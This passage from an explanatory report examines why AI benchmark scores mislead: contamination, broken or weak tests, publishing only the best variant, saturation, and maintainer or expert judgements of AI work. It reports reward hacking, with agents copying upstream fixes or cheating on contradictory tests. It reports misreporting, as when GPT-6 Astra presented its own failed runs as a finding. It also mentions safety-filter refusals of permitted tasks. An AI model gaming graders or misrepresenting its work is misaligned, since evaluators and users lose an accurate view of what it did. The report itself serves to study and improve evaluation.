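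Desai and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations to save computing time. Suppose the café owner pastes in her lease, asks some general questions, and mentions only in her fourth message that the landlord's notice arrived 24 days ago. A good assistant would connect this with the 28-day deadline in the lease and tell her that she has four days left to claim compensation. A single-turn test would put the lease and the date in one prompt, which removes most of the difficulty. Some tests, such as τ-bench, involve several turns, but the Sydney researchers still list multi-turn tests first among their recommendations.

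Benchmark tasks also tend to be more clearly defined than real ones. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of paid digital work: Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect models that make progress on these tests to become more useful in practice too. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a model with a high score might still be unable to do a whole job, where someone first has to work out what needs doing.

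Some test designers now include the incomplete instructions and conflicting records found in real work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) does this in 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files. In one, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A grader whose answer key covered only the question Anna asked would have given the agent full marks. Surge AI, like Mercor, sells data and training services to AI developers, so it too benefits from showing that ordinary tests are too easy.

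Researchers can also search for gaps without deciding in advance where to look. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They measured how well a benchmark covered each concept by how strongly its questions activated that concept in the model. Weighting the model's scores by the same activity showed which concepts it performed poorly on. Across ten benchmarks, the questions never noticeably activated 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Several of these concerned the law or how an assistant should behave in a conversation, such as keeping professional boundaries during role-play, while English football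 was among the best-covered concepts. The method can't detect a gap in a concept that the autoencoder hasn't learned, and the researchers tried it only on small open models. A missing concept also isn't always a fault, because it may be irrelevant to what the benchmark measures, as football is to a maths test.

### Representative work or valuable work

Even with tests for every occupation, designers would have to decide how much each kind of work should count. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that weighting work by its share of the economy is a mistake because the effects of AI are very unevenly distributed. In the writers' view, many tasks don't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2, so a test of frontier models should concentrate on the work where those models will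 matter most.

The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. It deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. When GDPx launched in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

The weights given to different fields, like those given to items in a rubric, can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 90% on office administration and 10% on chip design, while model B scores 85% and 30%. If administration makes up 95% of the test, A scores higher overall, with 86% to B's 82%. If the two fields count equally, B scores higher, with 57.5% to A's 50%.

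Kan and colleagues have a good case for their choice of tasks if the aim is to track the frontier. Models soon score near the maximum on a test full of routine tasks, and the test then can't detect an advance in chip design, however valuable. But their selection depends on a forecast of where expensive models will be worth their price, and a test without real estate tasks can't show that the forecast was wrong about real estate. Their test is also of little use to people who do ordinary work with cheaper models. A representative test is more informative for them, provided it reports results for each occupation separately.

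GDPx also has too few tasks to reliably rank models with close scores. The model that scored 19.3% leads Fable 5.2 by 2.9 points, but with 206 equally weighted tasks, the margin of error on its score could be as much as 5 points. Each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so a law firm should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the legal results.

Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues count these refusals as failures on their main leaderboard. Their second leaderboard leaves out the three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either could be called correct, because the main leaderboard measures how useful the models are in practice and the second comes closer to measuring their intelligence. The main leaderboard is more relevant to a biology company choosing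 a model, because a refusal leaves the company's work undone.

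## What makes a reported score misleadingly high or low?

A well-chosen set of tasks can still produce a misleading score. The answers may have been in the model's training data, the grader may be wrong about what counts as correct, or a developer may publish only its best result. Most of these problems raise scores, but some lower them, and faulty tests can do both on the same benchmark.

### Contamination

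*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions can get into training data. A developer's web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. A fine-tuning dataset may contain similar questions and answers. A developer may also include the test on purpose. Developers can search their data for exact copies and delete them, but this misses paraphrases.

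Outsiders usually can't check the training data for test questions, so they look for signs in the model's behaviour. A model may predict the test's text suspiciously well, complete a question from its first half, or do worse on new questions of the same kind. For example, researchers wrote GSM1k as a new equivalent of the GSM8K maths problems, and *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy on the two differed by up to 8%. Each of these signs can have another cause. For instance, the new questions may happen to be harder.

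*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a method whose results are harder to explain away. The researchers gave four base models (models that have only been pre-trained) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Base models tend to continue in the same format, so one would expect them to invent more questions. Some instead wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. One reproduced a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

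Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% and 0.8%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
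| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjusted averages can be lower or higher than the scores the models would have earned without contamination. The adjustment can lower a score too much because a model might have answered a leaked question correctly anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to 3.7%, which surely understates its ability to write short programs. The adjustment also misses paraphrased questions and any that a model remembers but doesn't recite, which can leave a score too high.

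*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to the answers during training raises a model's score. It used 2,048 programming tasks that nobody could solve by skill alone, because the right choice among four options depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not contain. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so only one copy had seen the answer to any given task. Singh did this for two models and two programming languages. Without exposure, the copies scored about 25%, as guessing would. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large on paraphrased tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), so rewording a leaked question may not remove the advantage. These figures can't be subtracted from real scores as a standard correction, because the effect varied by model and language, and Singh repeated each training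 record 32 times.

Contamination can also affect agents. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a command line, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but hidden tests check four of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, and the model gave those four ranges. An LLM judge found that when it was simply working on the tasks, the model mentioned hidden requirements in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

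The usual remedy is to use new questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent ones, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models compress newly published text. Other benchmarks use original tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 programming tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions were never contributed to the public projects involved.

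New questions may soon become familiar to models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested agents on altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score dropped from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have become too familiar with the originals, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing both versions on people who had seen neither could help show whether they are.

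### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix faulty tasks. In 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, which kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass.

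The most common fault was an overly strict test. In one task, the tests come from the original human fix and call a function named "get_annotation". The task description never mentions this name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for work that the description doesn't ask for. One human fix dealt with three reported problems, but the task description covers only one of them. A model that fixes that problem correctly still fails the tests for the other two.

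Such faulty tests increase the advantage that contamination gives, because they lower the scores of models that work only from the description, while a model that remembers the human fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

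### The arithmetic of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but retracted the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In one broken task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

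OpenAI estimates that overall about 30% of the tasks, or 219, are broken. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed the other 75, about a third of the broken tasks. If it failed any sound tasks, it passed more than 75 broken ones.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests don't check enough to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. But of the 249 tasks they counted as broken, the model passed at least 105, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. The model may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the fix, or looked it up, and the score alone doesn't show which.

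### Tests that accept wrong work

Tests that check too few cases raise scores by letting incorrect solutions pass. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the solution has to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 solutions pass without doing the conversion.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for gaps like this throughout the benchmark. They used language models to write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had a model write plausible but wrong solutions, and added tests to catch the ones that passed. This gave them stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

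The new tests may have been too strict and rejected some correct solutions, though Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing requirements specific to the human fix. Even so, SWE-bench Verified seems to have large errors in both directions. These partly cancel out in the total, but they will mislead a developer who uses the results on individual tasks to decide what to improve.

Designers increasingly treat a benchmark as software that needs maintenance. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight more tasks and fixed 19. Because of these changes, readers can't directly compare scores from different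 versions.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can get a higher score without improving its model by testing several equally good variants and publishing the best result. Suppose ten variants have the same true ability, and their measured scores differ from it by normally distributed random noise. The best score falls below a given level only if all ten do. For that to happen half the time, each score must have a 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%, chance of falling below that level. In a normal distribution, that level is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best of ten scores typically exceeds the average by about that much.

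Devstral-2's ten runs on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so publishing only the best run would typically add about 1.7 points to the reported score. A reader who sees only that run can't tell that there were nine others.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies could test variants of a model privately on Arena without having to publish the ratings. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,059 and 1,097.

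Most of the researchers' critique is about fairness between companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which the companies could use to train models to appeal to its voters. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

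Arena replied that any developer could test variants, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by an LLM judge, not by the site's voters. It also disputed the size of the gain from private testing. The researchers' simulation put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

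Arena's note usefully distinguishes choosing a better variant from choosing a lucky one. Helping a developer find its best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. But the overlapping margins don't refute the critics, because the gain from picking the luckiest variant comes from that noise. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of ten such copies would gain about 16 points. That is far less than 100 points, but enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the ranking. A variant can also be better only at pleasing voters, who reward length and formatting.

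Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address developers choosing their best variant. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would reduce the effect of luck on the chosen variant's rating. The critics' proposal to publish every variant's rating would also show readers how many attempts a developer had made.

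### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model satisfies the grader without doing the task, as agents did in Liu and Han's early runs when they downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how the coding company Cursor checked for this on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed each project's later history and blocked most internet access:

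| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Usual harness | Restricted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Cursor competes with the other developers, but its own model had the largest drop in the study.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's 87.1% (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points when restrictions stopped it from looking up answers. It apparently solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the retrieved fixes. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research, so the 14-point drop may overstate the effect of copying. Similarly, a model that saw test questions in training might have answered some of them correctly anyway.

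Question-answering tests have the same problem when models can search the web. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter cites a study in which some models' performance fell by 15% after researchers blocked a site that held some of the test data. He also describes an experiment with programming tests that contradicted each other, so that only a model that cheated could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often models cheat on tasks that have an honest solution.

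Testers can restrict what an agent can access, and they can read its records afterwards. But blocking the internet makes the test less like real work, where finding an existing fix is often sensible. Jain therefore recommends that testers decide which behaviour they want to measure and state what access the agents had.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how well 60 text benchmarks still separate the best models, and found high or very high saturation in 29. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

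R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap, and saturation index = e^(−R²).

An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap, and the researchers counted 0.7 or more as high.

The count of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so to stop the largest from dominating, the researchers treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. If the test is treated as having about 32 questions, the standard error is 6.2 points and the index is 0.79, which is high. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points and the index is below 0.001, which is very low. When the researchers switched to actual test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category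 out of five, although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

In a study of 60 benchmarks, older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

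Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but scores can also level off because of faults in the test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and many of the remaining failures were on tasks with faulty tests. Larger tests and harder questions can show differences between models again. Terminal-Bench instead removes a task once all the latest models solve it in all five attempts.

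### Scores that are too low

A low score may mean only that the tester gave the model a poor prompt, an unsuitable harness or too little time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran the same OpenAI models on the repaired Terminal-Bench in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and terminus-2. Accuracy was up to 29.9 points lower in terminus-2. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the models could do the work but had run out of time.

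Token limits have a similar effect, especially on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed budget can therefore make a model look unable to do a long task when it only ran out of tokens.

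AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling added four points, the five doublings from 1 million to 32 million tokens would add 20. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Testers can publish scores at several budgets so readers can find the one closest to what they would spend. Someone who will pay only 50 cents per task may get worse results than the published score suggests, even if that score understates what the model can do.

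Scores also go out of date. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro rose by an average of seven points a month, although shortcuts and contamination may account for part of the increase. A study that took eight months to publish could have reported 23.3% as the state of the art when the best models were already scoring 80.3%. To judge whether a score is current, readers need the test date and model version as well as the publication date.

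### Which errors change the ranking

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible for every model. Two models that would otherwise score 90% and 80% will score 63% and 56%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. Most of the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were of this kind. Buchanan and colleagues found that repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958. The old scores were good enough for choosing between agents, but not for deciding whether an agent could do a particular job.

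Other errors depend on how a developer trained its model, how the model behaves during the test, or how many variants the developer tried, and these can easily change how models rank. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last among the four base models when the researchers counted answers to leaked questions as wrong. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain found that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points in the usual harness but lost by more than four in the restricted one.

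Thin tests help some agents more than others. According to the conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026), all 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified changed rank under stronger tests, and the top agent fell to fifth. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. Some of this change is unsurprising, because only 2.4 points separated the original top five.

A faulty benchmark can also distort an index that averages several tests. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, a discrepancy that readers could see in the separate scores but not in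 the index's average.

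## How much AI work passes when the people who need it are the judges?

Software tests check whether code does certain things when it runs. The people who maintain a program also have to read the code, fit it into the rest of the project and keep it working for years, so they may reject a change that passes every test. Employers and clients likewise care whether they can use work as it stands. Several groups have asked such people, or experts standing in for them, to judge AI work. In each case, the model had done the work alone.

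### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study that tested whether a model that scores, for example, 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the problems that users report in real projects. The study used code changes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had already produced in Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For its main comparison, METR used the 265 changes that had passed the automated tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed. That assumption seems safe, because when maintainers reviewed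 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, they found only one task where a valid fix had failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the problems were reported. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being ready to merge. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, though they knew the changes had passed a set of tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so the maintainers also had to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

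METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them, or 68%. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% ready to merge, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, on which competent reviewers can differ.

### What dividing by 68% does

If maintainers turn down a third of the changes that their own projects once accepted, their raw acceptance rate is too harsh a measure of AI work. METR therefore calculated

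adjusted rate = share of tasks with a change the maintainers would merge / 0.68.

If reviewers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

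The size of the gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR did not account for the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 47 human changes. The gap would still be large at either end of that range, at about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

It also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so their figures could reflect the project's standards, the reviewer's strictness, or both.

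METR also converted the results into time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. METR is confident that the difference is large but not in the exact figures, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length and the curve used to estimate the horizons has to extend beyond the data.

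### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

Some of the rejected changes were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. In the most serious cases, the maintainer found that the change did not properly fix the reported problem, even though it passed the tests written for that fix.

The reasons for rejection differed between models in ways not visible in their test scores. Claude Opus 4 had 60 changes that passed the tests and GPT-5 had 61, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted barely more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it had improved. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

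METR found weak evidence that the gap between the automated score and the adjusted acceptance rate was growing. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score. I would not conclude anything about the trend from these figures.

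METR lists several other limitations. It studied part of one benchmark with one harness, and the newest model dates from late 2025. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The tasks were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so the study can't show how maintainers would receive a large new feature.

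### FrontierCode 2.0

A benchmark designer can also write the maintainers' standards into the grading, and then test new models without asking the maintainers again. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this with FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work on their own projects into a problem and a list of criteria.

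Automated tests check whether the code works. Other programs check that the agent changed only files it had reason to change, and that its own tests fail on the old, faulty code, as useful tests should. An LLM judge reviews qualities such as readability. The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

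One task is to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output looks the same today, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should fail a solution, so Claude's scored zero even though it worked.

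The second version of FrontierCode came out in October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

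The stricter standard spread the models out and changed their order:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
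| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that clears every blocker scores at most 100%, and any other solution scores zero, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have cleared every blocker. If those solutions scored 85% on average, for example, about 58% of all solutions would have passed. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

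The maintainers don't look at the solutions, so the result depends on how well tests and an LLM judge apply the maintainers' criteria. To check this, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and tried to write a valid solution that the criteria would wrongly reject. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, but this makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's review of the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, gave the verdict "Not enough info".

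The standard may also be higher than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the merged versions. Some of those human contributions might therefore fail a blocker too.

The reported score also depends heavily on which tasks are included. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

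### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, judged AI agents as an employer would, by trying to get them to do his own job. They failed all his tasks, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. His *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

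In October 2026 Epoch AI extended the exercise to other staff. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

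Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on rubrics that describe what Epoch AI expects from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. Epoch AI would have rejected all of this work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

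In one of the research design tasks, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. One mistake like this can make an experiment useless even if the work meets most of the rubric. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

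The result was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard.

On one task, making a basic chart, Fable 5.1 usually produced acceptable work on the first try, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is probably the most direct evidence of usefulness from the test, because an employer changed how it works. But if Epoch AI drops each task once models can do it, the average score will cover only the tasks they still fail, and it could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

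Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI may have higher standards for a chart than many offices do. But the method is cheap enough for other employers to copy, and they would learn more from trying it on their own tasks than from Epoch AI's result.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers far more occupations, with 44 drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief, filling in a spreadsheet or preparing slides, and supplied the files needed to do them. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

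The figure usually reported for GDPval is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The experts only compare two versions, so a score of 83% does not mean that an employer could use 83% of the work unaltered. The score also counts all losses equally, from a slight shortfall that a client might barely notice to a failure that might lead the client to sue.

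The tasks are also fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham point out, so the model never has to find out what the client wants.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields. The fields include architecture, 3D design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The average project is worth $600 and represents about 25 hours of work.

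Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes work that meets this standard as good enough for a paying client to accept.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5% of projects, or about six, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026 the best score was 16.1% (also reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 16.1% is nearly 5 points, so the rise since launch is far too large to be chance. Anthropic has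 since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current best score is probably higher.

The automation rate counts projects, not money or hours. If the agent succeeds mostly on small jobs, the 16% of projects it completes may account for much less than 16% of the $144,000. The evaluators' standard may also be stricter than the market's. A client who commissioned an animation for $600 might accept a slightly worse one that arrived within an hour for $20, which the evaluators would record as a failure. But these clients had chosen to pay a professional, and some would have had no use for a cheaper, worse version.

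### Why the results can't be averaged

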